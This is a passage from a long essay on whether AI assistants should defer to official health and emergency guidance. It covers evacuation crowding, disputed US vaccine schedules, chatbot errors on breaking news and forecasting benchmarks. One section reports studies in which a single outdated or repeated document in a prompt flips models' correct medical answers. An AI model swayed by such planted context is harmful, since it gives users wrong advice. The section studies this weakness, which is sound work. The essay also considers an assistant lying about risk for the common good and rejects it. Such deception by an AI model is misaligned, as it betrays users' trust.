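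| Who leaves | Cost of leaving | Loss on the coast | Loss inland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50,000 | 18,000 | 68,000 |
| Coast only | 1 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Coast, plus inland households until leaving costs 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

Most of the harm comes from advice that ignores how crowded the road is. If everyone follows advice that suits an empty road, the result is worse than if nobody leaves. In the last row, each household still does what is best for itself, but households know how bad the road is and stop setting out once the harm from leaving reaches 2 units. The total is then only slightly higher than if the inland households had all stayed.

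An assistant with live traffic data can avoid much of this harm, though not all. If 9,000 households ask within the same half-hour, the road is still empty when each of them asks, so the assistant would have to predict the jam from the number of people asking. It can't see that number from within a single conversation, so the developer would have to supply it.

The same conflict arose during the mask shortage of early 2020, because buying a box of surgical masks passed the test for each shopper. The assistant could have avoided the conflict by recommending a cloth scarf. It should look for an option like this first, but there may not be one on a crowded road.

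### Shading advice for the common good

In the table, if everyone would otherwise have left, telling the inland families the truth about the road would save 80,000 units. Telling them that their risk is 0.5% when the assistant believes it is 2%, so that they stay at home, would save 81,000. The lie gains only another 1,000, and only if the assistant is right about the traffic.

The lie would also cause harms that the table leaves out. A family may use the risk figure for other decisions, such as whether a grandmother who depends on an oxygen machine should go to relatives early. If people find out about the lie, they may ignore the assistant's true warning in the next storm. The Surgeon General's post about masks had this weakness, because it mixed a request to save supplies with a claim about what masks do.

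An assistant can appeal openly to the common good instead of giving people a false risk figure. It could tell an inland family, "You would be slightly safer if you left now, but families on the coast need the road, and the county is asking your area to wait until this evening. I would wait." A useful test is whether the advice would still work if the user knew the reason for it. Anyone willing to help would still agree to this request, but a false risk figure stops working once people know it is false.

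An assistant can reasonably ask a shopper to wear a scarf instead of a surgical mask, but it should not, on its own initiative, ask someone on the top floor of a burning tower to wait while others use the stairs. Waiting could kill that person, and the decision belongs to a commander who can see the stairs and will have to answer for it. If officials have set the order in which people should leave, the assistant should pass it on with the reason, but still tell anyone in immediate danger to get out.

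Some people will decline an open request. An inland resident who asks whether they would be safer leaving is entitled to an honest yes, and some who hear it will leave. In the table, their departures leave the coastal households another 1,000 units worse off, and an assistant that won't deceive anyone has to accept that loss.

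## Which body counts as official when authorities contradict one another

Residents of Grenfell Tower had guidance from one fire brigade, but an American parent asking about vaccines in autumn 2026 could find a federal schedule that a court had suspended, an older one that the court had restored, a shorter list signed by the President, and another from the country's paediatricians. All four views on how an assistant should answer give official guidance some role, so an assistant following any of them has to work out whose guidance counts as official.

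### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC said that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". On 19 November 2025 it replaced this with the statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change. Career scientists at the agency said they had no part in the change, and medical societies, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, rejected it.

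In September 2026 the CDC's page *Autism and Vaccines* still had its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk added, above text in which the agency disavowed the claim. An assistant whose search tool returned only the heading would have reported the opposite of the agency's position.

Suspicion that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism grew out of a 1998 paper on 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Researchers have since looked for a link in far larger groups, including 657,461 Danish children followed by Hviid and colleagues (2019). Children who had the vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data fit anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so even a 2% higher rate would mean only about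 two extra cases in every 10,000 children.

The CDC's central argument is that studies have not ruled out a link. But scientists cannot run a study to show that one thing does not cause another, as Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation said in a CNN report reposted by The Atlanta Voice. They can only show that any effect must be smaller than some figure, as the Danish study did. Under the agency's new standard, even the claim that tap water does not cause autism would not count as evidence-based.

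The CDC concedes that government-commissioned reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a "high strength of evidence". Its position is stronger on the other infant vaccines, which researchers have studied less. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government, judged the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine inadequate to accept or reject a link. But there is some evidence on infant vaccines as a group. DeStefano and colleagues (2013) compared 256 American children with autism and 752 without it, and found no difference in how much vaccine antigen (the material that provokes an immune response) they had received by age two.

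For signs of an actual link, the CDC points to a survey in which parents of babies vaccinated against hepatitis B in their first month reported autism three times as often. Reviewers had already found that survey insufficient. The CDC also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines. The study reported no increased risk overall, but the CDC picks out a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018, a result from the supplementary tables. If researchers make a hundred comparisons, about five will look statistically significant by chance even when there is no real effect, so a single result chosen afterwards is weak evidence.

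The change should have had little effect on the estimate of an assistant that already knew these studies. Suppose the assistant gave a 1% chance that infant vaccines cause some autism. If the new text was bound to appear because the secretary wanted it, the text is no evidence of a link. Suppose instead that the assistant saw a 20% chance that the text came from an honest review and an 80% chance that it was ordered. An honest review would reach this conclusion half the time if there were a link and 1% of the time if there were not, while an order would produce the text 95% of the time either way. The assistant's estimate should then rise from 1% to about 1.1%.

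### Rival vaccine schedules

The page was part of a wider dispute over the childhood schedule, the CDC's list of which vaccines children should have and when. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who had led the schedule's yearly update. The new members voted, among other things, to stop recommending routine hepatitis B vaccination at birth, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

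On 5 January 2026, after a memorandum from President Trump, the CDC's acting director bypassed even the new committee and approved a schedule that federal officials had written. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the schedule. The new schedule kept every vaccine but moved several, including those against flu and rotavirus, from a recommendation for all children to "shared clinical decisionmaking", in which parent and doctor decide together.

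The AAP and other groups had sued, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule and 13 of Kennedy's committee appointments for the duration of the case. That brought back the schedule of May 2025. On 10 August Trump signed an order recommending vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, down from 18 in 2024, as described in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). A parent who asked about a flu vaccine for a healthy child would have found the federal answer changing like this:

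| Date | Federal position on flu vaccine for a healthy child |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Recommended for all |
| 5 January 2026 | Parent and doctor decide |
| 16 March 2026 | Recommended for all, by court order |
| 10 August 2026 | Parent and doctor decide, according to the President; recommended for all, according to the restored schedule |

Groups of states, including the West Coast Health Alliance and the Northeast Public Health Collaborative, began issuing their own recommendations in September 2025. By 11 August 2026, 30 states had announced that they no longer relied solely on the CDC, according to *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP told families that the President's order changed nothing for them because it is not a law. On 2 September four of the largest medical societies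 published joint advice for the autumn without ACIP.

The courts have not settled the matter either. In September a federal judge in California let a coalition of states pursue its own challenge (Law360, *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*). In early October New York joined a lawsuit to restore the earlier recommendations for seven childhood vaccines (Asbury, 2026, *NYS joins lawsuit seeking return of federal schedule for 7 childhood vaccines*). The next day appeal judges questioned Murphy's order, and one said he could not tell what authority it rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). If they overturn it, the federal guidance on flu could change again without any new evidence about flu.

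Which body counts as official also depends on the parent's question. Many federal and state laws refer to the CDC's schedule or to ACIP, including rules on what insurers must cover and which vaccines pharmacists may give. An assistant that thinks the CDC is wrong about the science may still need its schedule to say whether insurance will pay. Which vaccines a pharmacist may give also depends on the state. Authorities can even disagree about the number of deaths. The CDC rejected Pennsylvania's report of two measles deaths and removed them from the national count, according to CIDRAP's *Vaccine recommendations and access, plus measles deaths*.

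### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. An assistant has read far more than most laypeople, but it can't run a trial or inspect raw data, so it often has to rely on the same evidence.

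Goldman doubts that laypeople can judge technical claims directly, but they may be able to see which side answers the other's objections. Someone with no training in statistics can spot a double standard in the CDC's arguments. The agency discounts the MMR studies because observational studies "cannot prove causation", then relies on weaker observational studies to suggest a link. Goldman also cautions that an expert may win an exchange through skill in debate, and the same caution applies when an assistant reads polished documents.

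Goldman argues that agreement among experts adds evidence only if the other experts could have reached a different view. Followers who would believe anything their guru told them add no support to his claim. Nearly all the relevant medical societies reject the CDC's new position, but many of the 30 states simply adopted the AAP's recommendations, so they don't count as 30 more independent judgments. The CDC's own list of reviews has the same weakness. For the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, it cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021, but the 2014 review relied on the 2012 one and the 2021 review found no new studies. The agreement among MMR studies is better evidence because separate teams studied children in several countries.

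Credentials are a form of third-party appraisal, and the CDC's name is a misleading credential here. The agency earned its reputation through staff and procedures that the administration has since replaced or bypassed. Because its web address is the same, a search tool that ranks pages by the standing of the site will rank the new text as highly as the old. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the agency.

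Murphy's ruling concerns procedure and does not assess the science. He held that the director could not change the schedule without going through ACIP, which would be just as true if the new schedule were an improvement. The Congressional Research Service offers better evidence on substance. It notes in its report that officials justified the January schedule by comparison with "peer" countries without making clear how they chose those countries, and gave little consideration to the burden of disease in the United States.

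Conflicts of interest are harder to use because each side accuses the other of having them. In *Dispatch from the Trenches of AAP v. Kennedy*, Jaffe (2026), a lawyer opposing the AAP, acknowledges that Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy founded, is his client and funds the suit. In *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge* (Jaffe, 2026), he accuses the medical societies of acting as trade groups that want to sell more vaccines. Paediatricians do earn money from giving vaccines, but Danish researchers do not receive those fees, and their results agree with what American paediatricians say.

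The CDC also now claims that it used to deny a link "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". If that is true, its old statement deserves somewhat less trust, as did the Surgeon General's post on masks, because he also wanted to save supplies. Such a motive wouldn't weaken the Danish data.

Goldman thinks track records can be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later be checkable by anyone. A layperson who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Kennedy's 2005 claim that autism was caused by thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, can be checked in a similar way. Manufacturers had by then removed thimerosal from nearly all routine vaccines for young American children, and autism diagnoses kept rising for years afterwards. More recently, Kennedy missed his own deadline for identifying the causes of autism.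 *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026 his research had produced no evidence linking vaccines to autism.

### The same tests on WHO's airborne claim

When WHO announced in March 2020 that Covid-19 was not airborne, Goldman's tests would have been much less helpful. Most national agencies agreed with WHO, which counted in its favour. An assistant could have suspected that many of them were copying, but discounting their agreement would only have made it less sure that WHO was right, without giving it a reason to believe the critics.

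Track record also favoured WHO, which had decades of experience with outbreaks, while few aerosol scientists had ever advised the public during one. Credentials did not help, because the dispute was partly about whether it mattered more to know how disease spreads on a ward, as an infection-control doctor does, or how long a particle floats, as a physicist does. To choose between them, a layperson would have to decide what kind of question airborne spread is, and most laypeople are badly placed to do that.

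WHO may have had an interest in protecting respirator supplies, but this is conjecture, and nobody had shown that the critics stood to gain. With so little known about motives, a reader had to compare the arguments. WHO's claim that the droplets were "too heavy to hang in the air" assumed the point in dispute, that the virus travelled only in heavy droplets. A careful reader could have noticed this in March and doubted WHO's certainty, but it was hardly enough to conclude that the virus was airborne. Comparing the arguments became much more useful over the following year, as critics published evidence from hotels and hospitals that was hard to explain by heavy droplets alone.

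Goldman's tests therefore work best on the CDC's page, where the evidence is old and plentiful and the sudden change came from a political order. They are weakest early in an emergency, when the critics have published little and have no track record.

### What each view implies

An assistant that repeats the CDC would have told a parent on 18 November 2025 that studies show no link between vaccines and autism, and two days later that this claim is not evidence-based. An assistant relying on older training data would have kept giving the first answer, which was right, but only because it had missed the change. Since March 2026, an assistant that repeats the CDC on flu vaccines has also had to follow the litigation to know which answer to give.

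Defenders of deference can switch to a broader rule, such as following the consensus of health agencies and medical societies worldwide. Suppose the assistant follows the majority of five bodies, each with a 1 in 20 chance of coming under political control. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least three are controlled is about 1 in 860. But if four of the bodies copy the fifth, politicians who control the fifth also determine the majority position, and the chance of that is 1 in 20.

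The broader rule also has drawbacks. An assistant that waited for a majority might have held back good advice on masks for much of the nine weeks between the CDC's change and WHO's. On airborne spread, it would probably have repeated the droplet account with even more confidence. Somebody also has to choose the five bodies, decide which ones copy others and notice when one comes under new control. A developer can do this in advance instead of leaving it to the model, but it still requires judging who is reliable, which deference was supposed to avoid.

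An assistant that weighs the evidence itself can judge fairly easily whether vaccines cause autism, because the studies are large and public. That success is little evidence of how well it would do in the first month of an epidemic, so letting it overrule the CDC on vaccines doesn't by itself justify letting it overrule WHO on a new virus.

The third view runs the risk of false balance, which Dixon and Clarke studied using this very topic. OpenAI's advice to use "reliable sources" doesn't settle the matter when the CDC is on one side and the AAP is on the other. Leaving the CDC out would be a mistake too, since a parent who later finds its page may conclude that the assistant was hiding something. An answer that avoids both problems might read:

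> The evidence is strongly against a link between vaccines and autism. Large studies in several countries have found no higher rate of autism among children who had the MMR vaccine. Researchers have done fewer studies of some other infant vaccines, but there is no good evidence of a link. The CDC's website now takes a different position. The health secretary ordered that change in November 2025, and it was not based on new findings.

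The answer mentions the disagreement and the reason for it, but doesn't give the two sides equal space. To answer this way, the assistant must first decide which side the evidence supports.

The fourth view works for some of these disputes. Trump called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots, but CIDRAP points out that nobody makes single shots for the US market. A parent who waits for them leaves the child unprotected during a measles outbreak, so an assistant can recommend the combined vaccine without first deciding whether separate ones would be better.

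It works less well on autism itself, because caution can justify either choice. One parent may skip a vaccine because the CDC has not ruled out harm, while another gives it because measles is dangerous. Suppose measles protection is worth 1 unit to a child and autism caused by a vaccine is a loss of 100. Refusing is then the better choice if the chance of the vaccine causing autism is above 1%. The top of the Danish range is about 0.02%, far below that, but a parent who took "not ruled out" to mean 5% would refuse. The assistant can't advise both parents well without telling them which figure is closer to the truth.

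### When the law limits what an assistant may answer

In some countries, developers cannot choose freely among these views. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public there. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that endangers national security, harms the country's image or spreads false and harmful information banned by law. The article does not require an assistant to repeat health agencies' guidance, but the authorities have wide power to decide which claims violate it.

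On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a cluster of patients with what looked like SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Four days later, police had him sign a reprimand for making false statements. The disease turned out to be a new one, Covid-19, but his warning was useful and much closer to the truth than silence. An assistant required to treat the police's position as true would have told other doctors to ignore him.

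In the United States, by contrast, Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models "shall prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Read plainly, this would protect a model that told a federal employee the CDC's page was wrong about autism. But the administration that changed the page also decides which models to buy, and a company that wants the contract may not want to risk finding out whether the administration reads the order that way.

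A government can influence answers without a law about AI. If developers build assistants to repeat the national health agency's guidance, whoever can edit the agency's website can change what the assistants tell millions of people by the next morning. Developers can reduce this risk by not treating any single body as the final authority. Where a law does restrict an answer, the assistant can at least tell users about the restriction, unless the law forbids that too.

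## Whether an assistant can tell at the time that guidance is wrong

On vaccines and autism, an assistant can draw on decades of published studies. In most emergencies it has little evidence and, at best, days to work with. It does harm whenever it casts doubt on sound advice. How readily it should doubt official advice depends on how often that advice is wrong and how well the assistant can tell when it is.

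### How often standing advice is wrong

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice proved no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of them (40%) and held up in 138 (38%), and the other 79 were inconclusive.

This doesn't mean that 40% of standing medical advice is wrong. Trials are expensive, and researchers tend to run them on practices that somebody already doubts. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers test 40 of the bad ones and 60 of the 900 good ones, 40% of the tested practices will fail, although only 10% of all practices are bad. A leading journal may also prefer trials that overturn a practice, which would raise the failure rate among the trials it publishes.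 Doctors also do many things that no agency has recommended, so the practices that fail weren't always official guidance.

Later counts were lower. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or about 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. It excluded 19 other candidates because a review of the wider evidence contradicted the trial. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the journals and specialties included, and all three studies are biased towards practices under doubt. They also miss bad practices that nobody has tested, but even so, 40% is a poor starting estimate of the chance that a page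 picked at random from an agency's website is wrong.

Another approach is to look at how long guidance lasts. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) kept its Covid-19 guidelines under continuous review from March 2020. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from these guidelines until August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median drug recommendation lasted 335, and a quarter of drug recommendations lasted 161 days or less. The median lifespan of NICE's ordinary guidelines had been 60 months. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites an estimate that about 20% of recommendations go out of date within three years.

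These figures include recommendations that NICE withdrew because they were no longer needed and edits that only corrected a link, so they are not error rates. But they give a rough estimate of how much guidance is due for a change on any given day. NICE changed or withdrew 954 recommendations, on average about 29 days after deciding that it should. Those recommendations spent a combined total of about 27,800 days waiting, which is 4.5% of the 616,293 days that all the recommendations combined were in force. Trivial edits raise this figure, but it leaves out mistakes that the agency has not noticed. WHO's position on airborne spread, for example, would not have counted as due for a change for months.

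If only about 5% of official statements are wrong, an assistant must rarely doubt sound statements for most of its doubts to be justified. Suppose it doubts 80% of the wrong statements and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it will doubt 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30% of its doubts will be justified. Catching every wrong statement would raise that to 34%, while cutting the false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. More of the advice is likely to be wrong early in an emergency. If 20% of statements were wrong, two in three of the assistant's doubts would be justified, even with the original 10% false alarm rate.

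### Chatbots that missed the current facts

An assistant can't judge guidance if it doesn't know what the guidance is. In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean. Hawaii's warning was in force from 2.43pm local time until after 10.30pm. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3.23pm and that "Hawaii is safe". Four minutes after making this claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were going on. People reported similar errors in the AI summaries above Google's search results. The tsunami did no major damage, so the mistakes probably hurt nobody.

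Grok misreported what the warning center was saying; it had not judged the warning unnecessary. Even a strict rule to repeat official guidance would not have helped, since Grok presented the false cancellation as official guidance. The correct reply four minutes later suggests that the right information was available. An assistant could avoid this kind of error by reading the center's own alerts and their issue times instead of piecing the situation together from posts and news stories.

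The other much-discussed failure concerned news, not guidance. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9am Eastern time, *Wired* asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, about the capture, as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

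*Wired* attributed the errors to training cutoffs. That version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024, which explains why the raid was missing from the model's training data, but not why ChatGPT answered without looking it up. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later. It searched the web and answered correctly, though its developer probably hadn't retrained the model in between. The Tow Center blames the automatic step that decides whether a question needs a search. The comparison isn't perfect because there was more coverage to find by then, but two other chatbots had answered correctly on the first morning. Perplexity gave a different explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it.

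A system that doesn't search when a question sounds absurd will fail when something extraordinary has happened. Perplexity's reply also told people who were right that they had been misled, much as WHO's fact check on airborne spread did.

### Old answers and old documents

Searching more often would have fixed the Maduro error, but an assistant can also give a wrong answer after finding an official document. The model may have learned an old answer in training, or the search may return one.

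*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on questions from the reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies and updates many of its reviews as new evidence appears. The verdict had changed on 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, most often from "not enough information" to a definite answer. The models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" from memory, and they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

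That result mostly shows that these models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, had learned little about the questions. A model that guessed at random among three verdicts would also pick the outdated one a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the models are biased towards old findings. Better evidence for such a bias comes from the public training data of the model OLMo 2, where older reviews come up more often than newer ones because people have had longer to repeat them online.

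Newer models have learned the well-known reversals of official guidance. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 official positions that had changed in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One was the advice to routinely give beta blockers to heart attack patients whose hearts still pump normally. All 12 models they tested did almost perfectly on medical advice that had changed years earlier. On recent changes, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61% for a small Qwen model.

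Ahmed and colleagues then repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, this time with one outdated document in the prompt. This turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones, even though the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. A developer that tells its assistant always to follow the official page it finds gives a very similar instruction, and may roughly double the harm an old page does.

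For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The advice was valid on the first date and out of date on the second, but few answers changed. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when the end date was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a table. The models' trouble with dates is partly understandable, since plenty of ten-year-old advice still holds and a date alone doesn't show that it has lapsed.

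Agencies could therefore help a good deal by marking old pages as superseded, as WHO did with its March 2020 brief but not with its fact check. Preferring recent documents in the search results helped less. When the dates were accurate, it cut the share of correct answers that went wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. But wrong dates, like the one in the catalogue entry for the CDC's page on face coverings, can favour the outdated document.

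### Sources that contradict one another

Documents can disagree even when all of them are current. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), an early study of this problem, examined the text of web pages, using 238 questions and models of the Llama 2 generation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) instead tested how much the source matters. They invented people, buildings and events so that no model could already know the facts, then gave 13 models pairs of tables that differed on one fact. Each table was attributed to a made-up government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual, and government agencies ranked highest overall.

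The models leaned towards official sources without being told to, but repetition easily overturned this preference. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models preferred the user's version. The repetition shifted their answers by 30 percentage points on average. When Schuster and colleagues attributed the two copies to different users, the shift was 34 points, but when they named both users above a single copy, it was only 6. The number of copies therefore affected the answers far more than the number of users.

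An assistant needs to discount agencies that merely repeat WHO, which is nearly the opposite of what the tested models did. Telling them to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. But these were open models answering multiple-choice questions with no chance to reason first, and an assistant that thinks before answering may do better.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) included models that do reason, among them Claude Opus 4.5. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as how common a disease was, and then gave its own estimate. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics. In a business scenario, for example, the source claimed to have measured a customer retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, but a sample of that size allows a precision of only about 1.7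 points.

When the models reviewed this claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the disease scenario, the flaw was an implausibly strong correlation. Five of the six models identified it in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. But when the models saw the same source alongside three others that disagreed with it, they mostly believed its numbers. Across the scenarios, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. In the disease scenario, the models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the statistic in at most 6% of cases, and even then most of these models usually trusted the source.

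In these tests, only one source contradicted the others. An assistant with this weakness could abandon sound guidance because of one technical-looking paper with false data, which roughly describes the Egyptian ivermectin trial.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They measured reliance on the source from 0, where the model ignored it, to 1, where the model adopted its figure. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call the overall effect blanket scepticism. That seems a little too strong for Opus 4.5, whose reliance fell about twice as far when the statistics were impossible. However, two of the other models relied on the source more with the checklist, whether its numbers were valid or not.

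The reviews of single claims also produced false alarms. All six models found something to criticise in every valid claim they saw. If 5% of guidance is wrong and an assistant objects to all of it, only 5% of its objections will be justified.

### Where AI beats an official forecast

In at least one field, predicting the paths of storms, an AI system already does better than the responsible agency. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports figures from a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). Up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than the NHC's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about level on storm strength. AI models also beat the official track forecast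 at nearly every range in the 2025 season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The NHC gives up some of this accuracy on purpose. Computer models' predicted tracks can swing back and forth every few hours, so its forecasters wait to see whether a shift is real before they move the official track very far. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions jumped around at first, while the NHC moved its track steadily east. James Franklin, the former branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. A family deciding whether to board up its house may prefer a slightly less accurate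 forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours.

An assistant could give the official forecast and add how the more accurate model's forecast differs from it. It would still need the county's evacuation order, because a more accurate storm track doesn't show how many cars the roads can take.

Hurricane forecasting suits AI because, as with rainfall, anyone can check a forecast within days. Each storm also brings a new forecast every few hours, so a developer soon has plenty of results to learn from and compare.

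It takes many results to show that one judge is slightly better than another. Suppose an agency is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an assistant on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 29 questions in every 100, and the assistant will be right on 17 of those. It would take about 900 questions to have an 80% chance of telling this difference from luck. Hurricane forecasters can collect that many results in a season or two, although forecasts of the same storm are not independent.

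Nobody can collect 900 checkable answers in the first months of a new disease. Whether Covid-19 was airborne was a single question, and in 2024 WHO's experts were still discussing what "airborne" meant. An assistant might have been better than WHO at answering such questions in 2020, but no one could have known that from its record.

### Language models against expert forecasters

DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts weather and doesn't answer questions in words. The closest evidence for the language models behind assistants comes from forecasting tournaments, where people and programs give probabilities for future events such as election results. The outcomes aren't known yet, so they can't be in any model's training data.

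The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the programs' scores against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
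| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program, and a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, so performance depends a good deal on which AI one asks.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable on its benchmark from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the programs were being compared with people who were no longer taking part. Good Judgment has an interest in defending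 its superforecasters' reputation, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where the professionals and the programs were forecasting in the same season.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of 527 forecasters, human and AI, scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none reliably beat it. An assistant that reads an agency's statement is in a similar position. Matching human experts doesn't justify overruling the agency unless the assistant's answer is also better than the agency's statement.

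Still, informed opinion of AI forecasting has risen quickly. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, although he has since worked with an AI forecasting company. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Specialised systems hold most of these records, and he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

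Alexander's main doubt is whether this skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as conditional questions about how likely one event is if another happens. Advice in an emergency depends on questions like these. A shopper deciding whether to wear a scarf needs to know how likely she is to catch or pass on the virus with it and without it. She will do only one, so nobody can score the estimate for the other. A trial can compare large groups of people, but in March 2020 no results from such a trial were available.

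Today's forecasters would be well suited to predicting whether guidance is about to change. On 30 March 2020, an assistant could have estimated the chance that the CDC would recommend face coverings by the end of April, and the answer would have come within the week. The shopper could have used that forecast, since an agency close to changing its advice has often seen good evidence for doing so. But the forecast would only have predicted what officials would do. In early 2026, someone who followed the courts closely but knew nothing new about flu might have foreseen that the federal advice on flu vaccines would change again.

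## How people react when told that guidance is uncertain

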